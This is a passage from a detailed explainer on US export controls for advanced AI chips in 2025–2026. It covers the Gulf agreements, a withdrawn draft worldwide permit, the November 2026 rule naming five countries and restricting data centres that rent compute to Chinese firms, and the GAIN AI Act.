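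Malaysia went further in October 2025 by signing an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States. The agreement mainly covers tariffs, but Malaysia also promised to cooperate on export controls for sensitive technology and to keep its companies from undermining them. Malaysia did not receive a guaranteed quantity of chips, and BIS still put it on the November 2026 list of named countries.

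Similarly, Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on economic security, but was still on the November list. The UAE joined the initiative in January 2026, and its embassy presents membership as a mark of trust. Governments have so far gained less from general promises of cooperation than from agreements about particular data centres and companies.

### The American AI Exports Program

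An executive order of July 2025 created another route, the American AI Exports Program, which starts with companies instead of governments. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to and explains who will build, own and operate the data centres. Officials then choose which packages deserve diplomatic support and federal financing.

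One package can serve several countries, which could save officials from negotiating the same terms repeatedly. But the companies still have to comply with export controls. A consortium with government backing would need a licence to export to Saudi Arabia like any other exporter, so the programme supplements country-by-country approval.

### Are bespoke agreements worth it?

Supporters of the Gulf agreements say the Gulf can supply the money and electricity that the American AI industry needs in large amounts. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who now advises Cisco, doubted in an interview that the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and energy and will reinvest in American data centres. Cisco has a commercial interest in the agreements because it is a partner in the Abu Dhabi campus and supplies Humain. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington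 think tank, values the November 2025 approvals as a regulatory precedent for later AI agreements.

Individual agreements can also include safeguards that would be hard to demand of every country. The best example is a system G42 is testing, which tracks each workload cryptographically to show US officials, in real time, who is using G42's American chips. If it works, it could reveal a Chinese company renting computing power in Abu Dhabi, which counting the chips in the building would not. However, Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, called the system "a voluntary framework", and the embassy describes it as a pilot. The system is promising, but it is too early to conclude that the UAE's chips are secure.

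It is also unclear how much the security terms differ between countries. The Commerce Department described Qatar's requirements as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. If they are, the negotiators varied the quantities and recipients more than the safeguards, and BIS could have published one security standard for all three countries. The AI Diffusion Rule set a single standard, which included details such as guard patrols and windowless server areas. The public descriptions of the Gulf conditions are only a few lines each, so outside experts cannot judge whether those conditions are stricter or weaker than the rule's.

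This opacity causes practical problems. An exporter can look up G42 in the regulations, but a server maker with a Saudi customer other than Humain has no published allocation to consult. A government seeking its own deal can see what others received but not exactly what they conceded. AGSI has similarly criticized the lack of clear public details about the Gulf agreements.

Investment commitments are also hard to check. The White House put the UAE's direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In July 2026 BIS valued it at more than $1 trillion. Actual investment is unlikely to have grown almost thirtyfold in about three years, so BIS was probably counting pledges. The promise to match Emirati data centres with American ones is more useful, because someone can eventually compare the two. But building data centres in the United States does not prevent the misuse of chips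 in the UAE. An official who must weigh investment against security may accept weaker security for a larger investment, and readers could not tell from the published terms.

The approvals of November 2025 gave Washington leverage because they were small and both companies wanted far more. Carnegie had suggested using that leverage to get Gulf money out of Chinese AI and semiconductors. The White House's summary of the UAE agreement includes no such commitment, although Al Otaiba has since insisted that his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. When BIS lifted G42's limit in July 2026, it gave up some of this leverage, at least until the exemption expires in April 2027. Part of what Washington got in return was help in a war, which may have been valuable but has little to do with where the chips end up.

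Buyer governments also take risks, because they are spending heavily on data centres that depend on Washington's permission and on supply from a few American companies. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) described how turmoil at Nvidia threatened to complicate the Gulf's plans, and no government agreement can prevent such turmoil. The political risk may be greater, because Qatar's authorisation runs through 2028 and a new US president takes office in January 2029.

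## What would the worldwide permit drafted in early 2026 have required?

The Gulf agreements covered a few large buyers and left exporters without a general rule for everyone else. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted one, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". It would have required US permission for almost every export of advanced AI chips, even to close allies, with stricter conditions for larger purchases. The department sent the draft for interagency review on 26 February and withdrew it on 13 March.

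The government never published the text, so its contents are known only through journalists who saw a document or spoke to people familiar with it, and their accounts differ on some important points. Official descriptions of the planned rule are short. In its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year, the Department of Commerce promised to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and set up a "new, streamlined framework" for spreading US technology abroad. The Spring 2025 entry in the Unified Agenda, the government's list of planned rules, is similar but refers to rescinding only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Neither description mentions permits for allies or investment conditions.

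### Three steps by order size

Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) first reported the draft on 5 March. Press reports described three steps, measured in Nvidia GB300s or chips of equivalent power.

Purchases of up to 1,000 chips would have gone through a simple review, and some could have been exempt from the licence requirement. Alper and Nellis of Reuters, who saw a document describing the draft, reported that an exemption would require the exporter to monitor the chips and the buyer to use software that stopped them from being linked with others into a cluster. Without that software, ten buyers with 1,000 chips each could combine them into one system of 10,000. It is unclear from the reports whether a buyer could still link the chips within a single order. Training a large model depends on many chips working together, so a ban on linking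 even those chips would have made the exemption useless to many research groups.

For larger clusters, the company would have needed preclearance from the US government before anyone could apply for an export licence. It might have had to disclose its business model and let US officials visit the site. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from China's Fudan University, compares preclearance to the validated end-user programme. Preclearance would have been less generous, because validated end users can skip individual licences, whereas preclearance would only have allowed the application to go ahead.

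The last step would have applied to more than 200,000 chips owned by one company in one country. The host government would have had to make security commitments, and the United States would have expected "matching" investment in American AI infrastructure.

A GB300 can perform about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, nearly four times that of an H100. The lowest step therefore covered purchases equal to about 3,800 H100s, more than twice the annual allowance for small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule. The top step began at the equivalent of about 760,000 H100s, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited a national validated end user to 320,000 in one country by the end of 2027.

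Very few companies would have reached the top step. Fudan University gives the example of Nscale, a British company that plans to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. Even Nscale would have stayed below the threshold if it had divided those chips among several countries.

### Where the press accounts differ

The document that Alper and Nellis saw set out the conditions for larger orders differently.

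| Chips | Three-step account | Document described by Alper and Nellis |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Simple review | Licence possible, with a conditional exemption |
| Up to 100,000 | Preclearance, then a licence application | Government-to-government assurances |
| Up to 200,000 | Preclearance, then a licence application | Possible visits by US export control officials as well |
| Above 200,000 | Host-government security commitments and matching investment | Investment in US AI data centres or security guarantees |

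The accounts differ mainly on when the buyer's government becomes involved. In the three-step account, this happens only above 200,000 chips, so it would have affected a handful of projects worldwide. If Alper and Nellis's document reflected the final draft, many ordinary commercial orders would have involved diplomacy. A Japanese company that wanted 5,000 chips, for example, might have had to wait for its government to give the US government assurances.

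The accounts also differ on whether investment was compulsory. Alper and Nellis wrote that the United States was considering investments "or" security guarantees as a condition for the largest exports, so guarantees alone might have been enough for an ally. Fudan University, citing media reports, describes both as necessary. Journalists may have seen or heard about different versions. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that the 129-page text was BIS's sixth version.

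### What would a host government have had to certify?

The government would have had to assure Washington that the chips would be secure, though none of the reports lists the promises in detail. According to the document that Alper and Nellis saw, the administration had already required Saudi Arabia to give government-to-government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. The Commerce Department also confirmed that it was discussing how to formalise the approach it had taken in the Middle East. Other governments could therefore probably have expected requests like those made of the UAE about diversion and national security rules.

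A buyer can sign a certificate promising not to resell its chips or rent them to a Chinese customer, but only a government can promise to change its export laws or prosecute smugglers. By giving such an assurance, a government would also have been vouching for a company it might not own or control. The reports do not say whether other companies in the country would have lost access if that company had broken the rules.

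"Matching" investment is even harder to interpret. It could have meant a dollar spent in the United States for every dollar spent abroad, or an equal amount of computing power, as in the UAE's promise to fund American data centres at least as large as its own. Alper and Nellis describe foreign nations as the investors, while Fudan University expects the buyer to invest. It is also unclear whether projects already planned would have counted. A company that already intended to build in Texas might have met the condition at no extra cost, but a state-owned company with a limited budget might have had to choose between building at home and abandoning the order.

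The reports leave several practical matters open as well:

- how long preclearance and licensing would have taken
- on what grounds officials could have refused an application
- whether chips a company already owned would have counted towards the thresholds
- whether American cloud companies would have needed permits for their own data centres abroad

It is unclear who would have had to apply for the licences. Axios wrote that foreign buyers would have to obtain them, while Bloomberg wrote that companies would have to seek permission for their exports. Under existing rules, the exporter normally applies.

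### A uniform rule with bargaining at the top

For most buyers, the size of the purchase would have mattered more than the country. A Canadian company and an Indian one each ordering 10,000 chips would have gone through the same procedure, at least on paper. Blacklisted countries such as Russia would have remained cut off, and a separate policy covered China. Everywhere else, the country would have been decisive only when its government had to negotiate.

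Under the draft, companies from the 18 favoured allies would have gone through a review even for a small order, though they had faced no limit under the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies from the middle group of countries, such as India and Poland, might have been able to buy more than before, since press accounts of the draft mention no ceilings for individual countries. But their purchases would have depended on the judgement of US officials instead of a published allowance.

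In the draft they saw, Alper and Nellis also found no export controls on model weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. The Biden administration's older rule had controlled the export of certain weights so that the most advanced models would stay in secure facilities. Without such controls, a company that could not get chips might still have been able to obtain a powerful model trained elsewhere.

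### Was it a return to the AI Diffusion Rule?

In a statement on 5 March, the Commerce Department promised not to return to the Biden administration's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" diffusion framework, and presented the Gulf agreements as its model. But an industry source quoted by Axios called the draft "diffusion 2.0".

The department was right that the draft did not sort countries into three tiers. But the industry mostly objected to needing permission at all, and the draft would have brought back a licence requirement with almost the same scope as the one BIS had stopped enforcing, this time without the exemption for allies.

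The White House also distanced itself from the draft. A senior official told Axios that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls", and another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with a 129-page document in its sixth version. Axios also reported that a draft needs Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's signature before it leaves the department. The ideas may have been new to the White House, but BIS had clearly been working on them for some time.

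Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the draft could help the government tackle the diversion of chips to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. However, he considered the licence requirements "overly broad" because they applied globally, which raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies more than security.

The investment condition supports Khan's suspicion. Site visits and software that prevents clustering could plausibly make smuggling harder, but a new data centre in Ohio would not stop chips from leaving a warehouse in Europe. But the case for global reach is stronger than he allowed. A smuggler can set up a shell company in an allied country as well as in Malaysia, and a licence requirement that covers only some destinations gives smugglers a reason to move to the others. A light review for allies could have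 addressed this without asking their governments for money.

Investors took the news calmly. According to Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026), Nvidia and AMD shares fell at first, but Nvidia closed up 0.2% that day and AMD closed down 1.3%. Axios said chipmakers might welcome the new system if it approved applications quickly, and oppose it if it blocked major sales. Nobody outside the government could tell which was more likely. Neither Nvidia nor AMD responded to requests for comment.

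### Why did the department withdraw it?

Before BIS can publish a major rule, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, collects comments from other agencies. According to Axios, the budget office had until 12 March to return the results of that review. The next day its website listed the rule as withdrawn.

The notice gave no reason. A US official told Freifeld of Reuters only that the "supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft". The best explanation on record comes from an unnamed former official, who thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to combine global AI leadership with national security. The White House comments to Axios a week earlier fit that account. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Freifeld, 2026), an earlier version of the Reuters story,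 reported that people familiar with the draft had found it "quite burdensome" too, despite the department's promise of something simpler.

There may also have been a disagreement about who would control the bargaining, though this is inferred from Trump's general approach and no official has confirmed it. Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries and would probably want a say in how much each one received. A published rule with fixed thresholds would have given foreign governments a clearer idea of what they would have to do to get chips, but it would have left the president less room to change those terms.

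An agency can resubmit a rule after withdrawing it. The day after the withdrawal, Chemical Facility Security News predicted a revised version "sooner rather than later", because the AI Action Plan was an important part of the administration's agenda. As of mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier, BIS still planned to publish a replacement by the end of September, but it missed that date too. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House, called recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and warned that each change disrupted allies' plans for industry and AI, particularly in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

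### Did any of it return later in 2026?

The worldwide permit did not return, but some of the ideas behind it did. The July 2026 rule for the UAE is the closest to the draft's top step, because it gave one country special terms after its government promised security measures and investment. However, BIS exempted named organisations instead of setting conditions by order size, so G42 can buy 1,000 or 300,000 chips without a licence as long as it stays on the list. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that other organisations in the UAE apply to join the list by requesting an advisory opinion, and that the Commerce Secretary must notify them within five days of deciding. The rule allows 30 days for these decisions, while press accounts of the March draft mention no similar deadline.

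Covington points out that BIS relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule to keep requiring licences for everyone else in the UAE. The department had called that rule disastrous four months earlier.

The November 2026 rule carried out the formal rescission that the department had planned for the March draft, but the Bureau of Industry and Security treated it as a separate project. The bureau published the rule under the number 0694-AK50, while the department's regulatory plan lists the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule as 0694-AJ90. The November rule requires licences for five additional countries instead of the whole world, and its main size threshold concerns computing power supplied to Chinese and other restricted companies, not the total a buyer owns.

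BIS had drafted the March text itself, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. This change in authorship is consistent with the former official's account of a divided administration, although it does not prove that the same people stopped the earlier draft.

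Matching investment has never become a general legal requirement. Some individual agreements include investment pledges, such as the one with Qatar in November 2026. Qatar's two allocations, of 100,000 and 200,000 chips, match two of the thresholds in Alper and Nellis's account of the draft, though this may be a coincidence. Most allies have no such agreement and generally do not need one to buy chips.

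## How does the rule of November 2026 single out countries?

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to five named countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. This is narrower than the worldwide permit whose draft the US government withdrew eight months earlier. The rule also restricts data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, tightens the checks on chip foundries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

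According to Morrison Foerster, BIS replaced the worldwide licence requirement with the earlier one for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and then added the five countries. The three groups reflect concerns about national security, missile technology and arms embargoes. Exporters now need licences for roughly 50 destinations, not including India or Poland. BIS also dropped the Biden administration's control on model weights.

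### Which shipments need a licence?

The requirement covers exports and re-exports to the five countries, and transfers within them. A Taiwanese server maker needs a licence to send H100s to an Indonesian company in Jakarta, and so does a Dutch distributor that re-exports them to a Brazilian company in São Paulo. A reseller in Penang needs US permission to sell its servers to another Malaysian company, even though the servers don't cross a border. The requirement also covers related software and technology.

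BIS removed several licence exceptions along with the AI Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the one for advanced computing manufacturing. That exception could matter in Malaysia and Thailand, where many companies make electronics for buyers elsewhere.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says it named the five countries because of the risk of diversion. It calls that risk "higher-than-normal" in the rule's summary and "unacceptable" a few pages later. These are different tests. Any busy trading centre could have a higher-than-normal risk, because more chips pass through it and more middlemen handle them. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on how much diversion officials will tolerate and what else they could do about it.

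### The exemption for American companies

No licence is needed if the chips are going to a company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in the United States. A Taiwanese server maker can therefore supply a Microsoft data centre in Malaysia without applying to BIS, but it needs a licence to supply one that belongs to a Malaysian, Japanese or German company.

The exemption depends on reporting. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the American companies file the reports monthly. Morrison Foerster writes that the duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips. The difference matters because an American buyer could lose its exemption if its supplier fails to file. The contract between them should settle who collects the information and who pays if a shipment is held up.

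BIS may have made the exemption because US authorities can audit and prosecute an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, who have to wait for a decision on the same chips. Companies from close allies don't get the exemption. A Japanese company, for example, can generally buy H100s without a licence for a data centre in Osaka, but not for one in Singapore.

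### How will BIS judge the applications?

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced case-by-case review for licences under the separate data-centre control. Its summary of the five-country requirement includes no such statement, so the same policy may not apply to an ordinary sale in Thailand or Brazil.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already reviews exports of certain chips to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A presumption of denial for the five countries would therefore leave a Thai company that wanted H200s worse off than a Chinese one, which would be hard to defend in a rule meant to keep chips from China. A presumption of approval would mainly give BIS a record of buyers and a chance to stop suspicious orders.

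Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day savings clause that lets shipments already en route when the rule took effect continue under the earlier rules, if they qualify. The clause doesn't cover servers still in a warehouse, even if the order for them has been signed.

The 30 days are separate from the rule's 90-day period, which applies to data centres that were already supplying Chinese and other restricted customers, not to exporters with unfinished sales in the five countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, incorrectly wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get the new licences.

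### The worldwide control on data centres

Under the second main part of the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre in any country if it knows that the data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Under the EAR, a supplier counts as knowing this if it is aware of a high probability that it will happen. A company also counts as based in one of these places if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

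The threshold is low by the standards of AI training. Converted into chips, it comes to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Under the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders, one buyer could have ordered more than twice that amount in a year without a licence.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work over linked sites. For example, an operator might rent 150 GB300s to Chinese companies from one building and 100 from another. The buildings supply about 9 million and 6 million TPP, both below the threshold. If they are linked, the total is 15 million and the control applies. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power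 that serves restricted customers from the rest. It also recommends that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power.

A country list would not have worked well for restricting chip rentals by Chinese companies. When a Chinese company rents chips in Johor, no hardware moves, so a list of risky destinations would only give it a reason to rent in Frankfurt or Dallas instead. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of the existing one, which already required a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Until November, the subsidiary could rent the same chips instead.

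BIS had left that option open for years. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR, and it confirmed this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule partly keeps that position. BIS requires a licence to supply chips to the data centre, not for the rental itself, so it regulates the cloud business through its hardware.

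The control still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to Chinese companies, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer has to get a licence, even if that party had nothing to do with the original purchase. Data centres that were supplying such customers before the rule came out have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence or, in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), "face future export restrictions". In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion has good reason to examine them closely.

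BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or posts to social media users, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. To rely on the exception, an operator needs to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is, because the same chips could also be used to train a language model.

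| | Five-country requirement | Data-centre control |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The chips are going to, or moving within, one of the five countries | The data centre will supply restricted companies |
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Anywhere |
| Main exemption | Recipients with US headquarters, if the supplier reports | Commercial recommender systems |
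| Transition | 30 days for qualifying shipments en route | 90 days for data centres already supplying restricted companies |

A single sale can fall under both controls. An American cloud company in Singapore is exempt from the five-country requirement, but BIS did not extend that exemption to the data-centre control. If its supplier knows the company will rent 300 GB300s to a Chinese customer, the supplier needs a licence.

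### An extra burden on chip designers

The list also affects companies that design chips. If a designer is located in a place where AI chip exports need a licence, BIS now gives the foundry fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's ultimate parent can also matter.

A company in Singapore that designs an advanced processor for cars could therefore find it harder to have the chip made in Taiwan, even if it would never be used in a data centre. The foundry has fewer ways to show that the chip is harmless, and may turn down a small order rather than take the risk. BIS justifies the change as a way to oversee companies that use advanced factories in other countries. That concern is easiest to understand for Chinese designers, but the new limits also affect local companies in the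 five countries, including companies with no connection to China.

### How does a country join the list, or leave it?

The Secretary of Commerce can add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Consulting one of them is enough, and neither can formally veto the choice. The affected government has no role in the process.

This power lets Washington respond quickly if smugglers move from Malaysia to, say, Vietnam's neighbours or another trading centre. It also means that an exporter planning a data centre in an unlisted country cannot be sure the country will still be unlisted when the last servers arrive, since large projects often take delivery in stages over several years.

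BIS explains how countries can join the list, but its summary of the rule includes no test for leaving it. The summary contains no target for prosecutions or inspections, no review date, and no promise to remove a country that adopts its own controls. Logically, a country would have to reduce the risk of diversion to an acceptable level, but without a published measure of that risk, its government cannot tell how much of a reduction is enough.

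Malaysia's own permit requirement did not keep it off the list. Any of the five listed countries could seek an arrangement like the UAE's, with exemptions for named organisations. This would help its largest data-centre companies, but the country would stay on the list. Removing it would probably require BIS to amend the regulations, since they name the five countries individually.

### Penalties for governments that tolerate evasion

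The rule comes with a warning to all governments, including those of countries that are not on the list. Commerce will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider these consequences, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system
- places on the Entity List for foreign companies or people involved, which means that suppliers need a licence to sell them US-controlled goods
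- temporary bans on exports to those companies or people

None of these measures is automatic. A new licence requirement would mean little to Malaysia or Singapore, which already have one, so import restrictions and a lower status are the more serious threats to them. Import restrictions could hurt companies that have never handled an AI chip, such as makers of furniture or medical gloves. They also make chip controls part of the dispute over tariffs, which Malaysia thought it had settled with Washington in 2025.

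The warning does not specify what counts as tolerating evasion. A government that knowingly protects a smuggling ring would clearly qualify, but it is less clear whether one that lacks enough customs officers, or has no law against re-exporting chips to China, would too.

### The unpublished draft of 2025

Malaysia and Thailand had been candidates for restrictions since at least July 2025, when press reports described a draft Commerce Department rule that would have limited AI chip sales to both countries. The rule was drafted out of concern that companies there were passing chips on to China, but BIS never published it.

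The draft shows that officials were considering naming specific countries well before they wrote the worldwide permit of early 2026. Over about 16 months, they went from two countries to the whole world and then to five countries. The reason for adding Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil to the original two is not public. Brazil is the most surprising addition, since it is far from the Southeast Asian trade routes that have dominated the debate on smuggling.

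### Why these five?

The main criticism of the list is that nobody outside the government can check it. *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), an article from Bureaucracy Times, a small news site that covers federal agencies, points out that the rule has no country-by-country account of the evidence. The article also finds no estimate of how much diversion the new licences would stop compared with better enforcement of existing controls.

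The article considers some possible reasons: Singapore is a centre for distributing technology and running data centres, Malaysia and Thailand have complex manufacturing and logistics networks, Indonesia's digital economy is growing, and Brazil is a large market. None of this, it argues, proves that a country tolerates illegal diversion. That is true, but BIS did not need to prove tolerance, because the list is based on risk. A country can have a high risk of diversion even if its government works hard to prevent it, though tolerance does matter for the penalties.

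The objection about evidence is stronger. Officials may have intelligence or open investigations they cannot disclose, but they could still release the number of suspicious shipments per country or describe the factors they weighed. BIS gave specific reasons when it improved the UAE's treatment in July 2026, and a government facing new restrictions needs an explanation at least as much.

There is no official reply to this criticism on record. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release is about remote access and does not mention the five countries.

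It is unclear who chose the countries. Johnson attributes the finding of a higher risk to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department issued the rule. But the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A government that wants to argue its case may have to persuade officials in more than one of these bodies.

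The scandal around Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, may have affected the rule's timing and perhaps Singapore's place in it. The scandal involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the scandal is unlikely to explain the whole text, which runs to 132 pages and which Wiley's lawyers described as "long-awaited". As Bureaucracy Times notes, the rule does not identify Megaspeed as its cause.

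### Comments and changes since 19 November

BIS issued the document as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson reports that the department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for skipping the usual notice. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. One argument for using it here would be that exporters might rush to ship chips before a deadline, although the 2025 draft suggests officials had known about the problem for more than a year.

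Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027. Companies can submit confidential business information if they also provide a public version, so a data-centre operator could show BIS its customer records without revealing them to competitors. BIS can change the list, the threshold or the exemptions in response to comments, but the rule stays in force in the meantime.

The list had not changed by 2 December, when Bureaucracy Times published its article. Singapore's government was already discussing the details with US authorities in mid-November, as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. Suppliers to those other investors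 now need a licence.

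## How do rules that put domestic buyers first differ?

BIS put Malaysia on its November 2026 list because of what might happen to chips there. Under a domestic-priority rule, officials would instead hold back a shipment because an American customer wants the same chips. The main attempt to write such a rule into US law is the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence). The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill. In January 2026 BIS adopted some similar conditions for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

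A shipment can pass a test based on the destination country and fail one based on domestic supply, or the reverse. Supply also changes faster than a country's standing. An exporter that can certify in March that no American buyer is waiting for the chips may be unable to do so in June, which makes a long contract risky.

### What would the GAIN AI Act have required?

The US House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a draft by Representative John Moolenaar, would have put American buyers ahead only of companies that were located in a "country of concern" or had their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The countries of concern were those in Country Group D:5 and Country Group E (a short list of heavily sanctioned states), plus Macau and Hong Kong. A German university would not have had to wait for American buyers. The bill would have covered a Chinese company's subsidiary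 in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian-owned company.

The bill applied only to chips designed or marketed for data centres. It covered those already on the US control list, close equivalents, and any chip that met one of these tests:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a total of at least 1,700 for the two

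The bandwidth test matters for chips like the H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. The H20 performs about 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its performance density of about 2.9 is also below the threshold in the third test. But its memory can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the bill's limit. Fast memory helps with running language models because the chip has to keep reading the model's parameters as it generates text.

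To apply for a licence, the exporter would have had to certify that it had given American buyers a right of first refusal. This meant that the exporter:

- had given public notice and allowed at least 15 days for inquiries
- would give preference to an American buyer that requested any quantity on the same terms and took real steps to complete the purchase within 15 business days
- had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one
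- could not reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog, or reduce production capacity for American buyers, within 12 months
- was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms

BIS would have had to refuse any application without this certification. It could still have refused an application that had the certification, so the supply test would have been in addition to the usual security review.

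Under the bill, a formal request that specified quantity, price and delivery time counted as a "backlog" if the seller could not fill it within normal lead times, even without a signed contract. The bill did not define "comparable". If BIS had treated the H20 as comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one late American order for Blackwells could have blocked H20 sales to China. A competitor might have placed an order to obstruct a sale, although the bill required BIS to write guidance on requests made in bad faith.

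An exporter that had told investors that demand exceeded supply would also have found it hard to certify to BIS that it foresaw no backlog.

### The exemption for trusted American companies

The House draft would also have loosened controls for some American companies. A "trusted United States person" could have sent chips without a licence to any country that was not a country of concern, provided it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would have needed safeguards against diversion and an annual audit or attestation. Entities from countries of concern could have owned no more than 10% of the company, and it could not have put most of its computing power abroad.

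An American cloud company could thus have expanded in Thailand without applying to BIS, a privilege similar to the one in the November 2026 rule. But the exemption may have contained a drafting mistake. It referred to sections 742.4 and 744.23 of the EAR, while BIS's main licence requirement for advanced chips is in section 742.6. Unless Congress or BIS had corrected this, trusted companies might still have needed licences.

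### How the bill changed, and why it failed

The first Senate text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025) on 2 September, was stricter about the most advanced chips. Its statement of policy called for denying export licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if no American buyer was waiting for them. The supply test applied to less advanced chips going to countries of concern. BIS would have refused to license an H200 for China under the Senate policy, but could have approved it under the October House draft once American buyers had declined it.

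The September statement also did not specify which destinations the flat denial applied to. Its literal wording covered an H100 for Germany as well as one for China, although the operative section's title referred to countries of concern. This may explain why descriptions of the bill differed. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, a press release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that chip sellers would have to serve US customers before selling "abroad". In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, after the Senate vote in October, MacKenzie wrote "countries of concern" instead.

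The Senate passed its defence bill for fiscal 2026 on 9 October 2025, with the GAIN AI Act as an amendment. According to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*, the act by then included the right of first refusal and the certification about backlogs. It passed in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described as noncontroversial, but the White House was already trying to stop it. The law firm Akin's alert *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it. The administration wanted American chips to spread as widely as possible and feared that the act would conflict with its recent deals on sales to China.

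The House left GAIN AI out of its own defence bill. In November, six senators, three from each party, introduced it separately as the US Senate's *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), which went to the Banking Committee. The final defence bill also omitted it. A year later, congressional leaders chose other chip measures for the next defence bill.

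### Are American buyers really going without?

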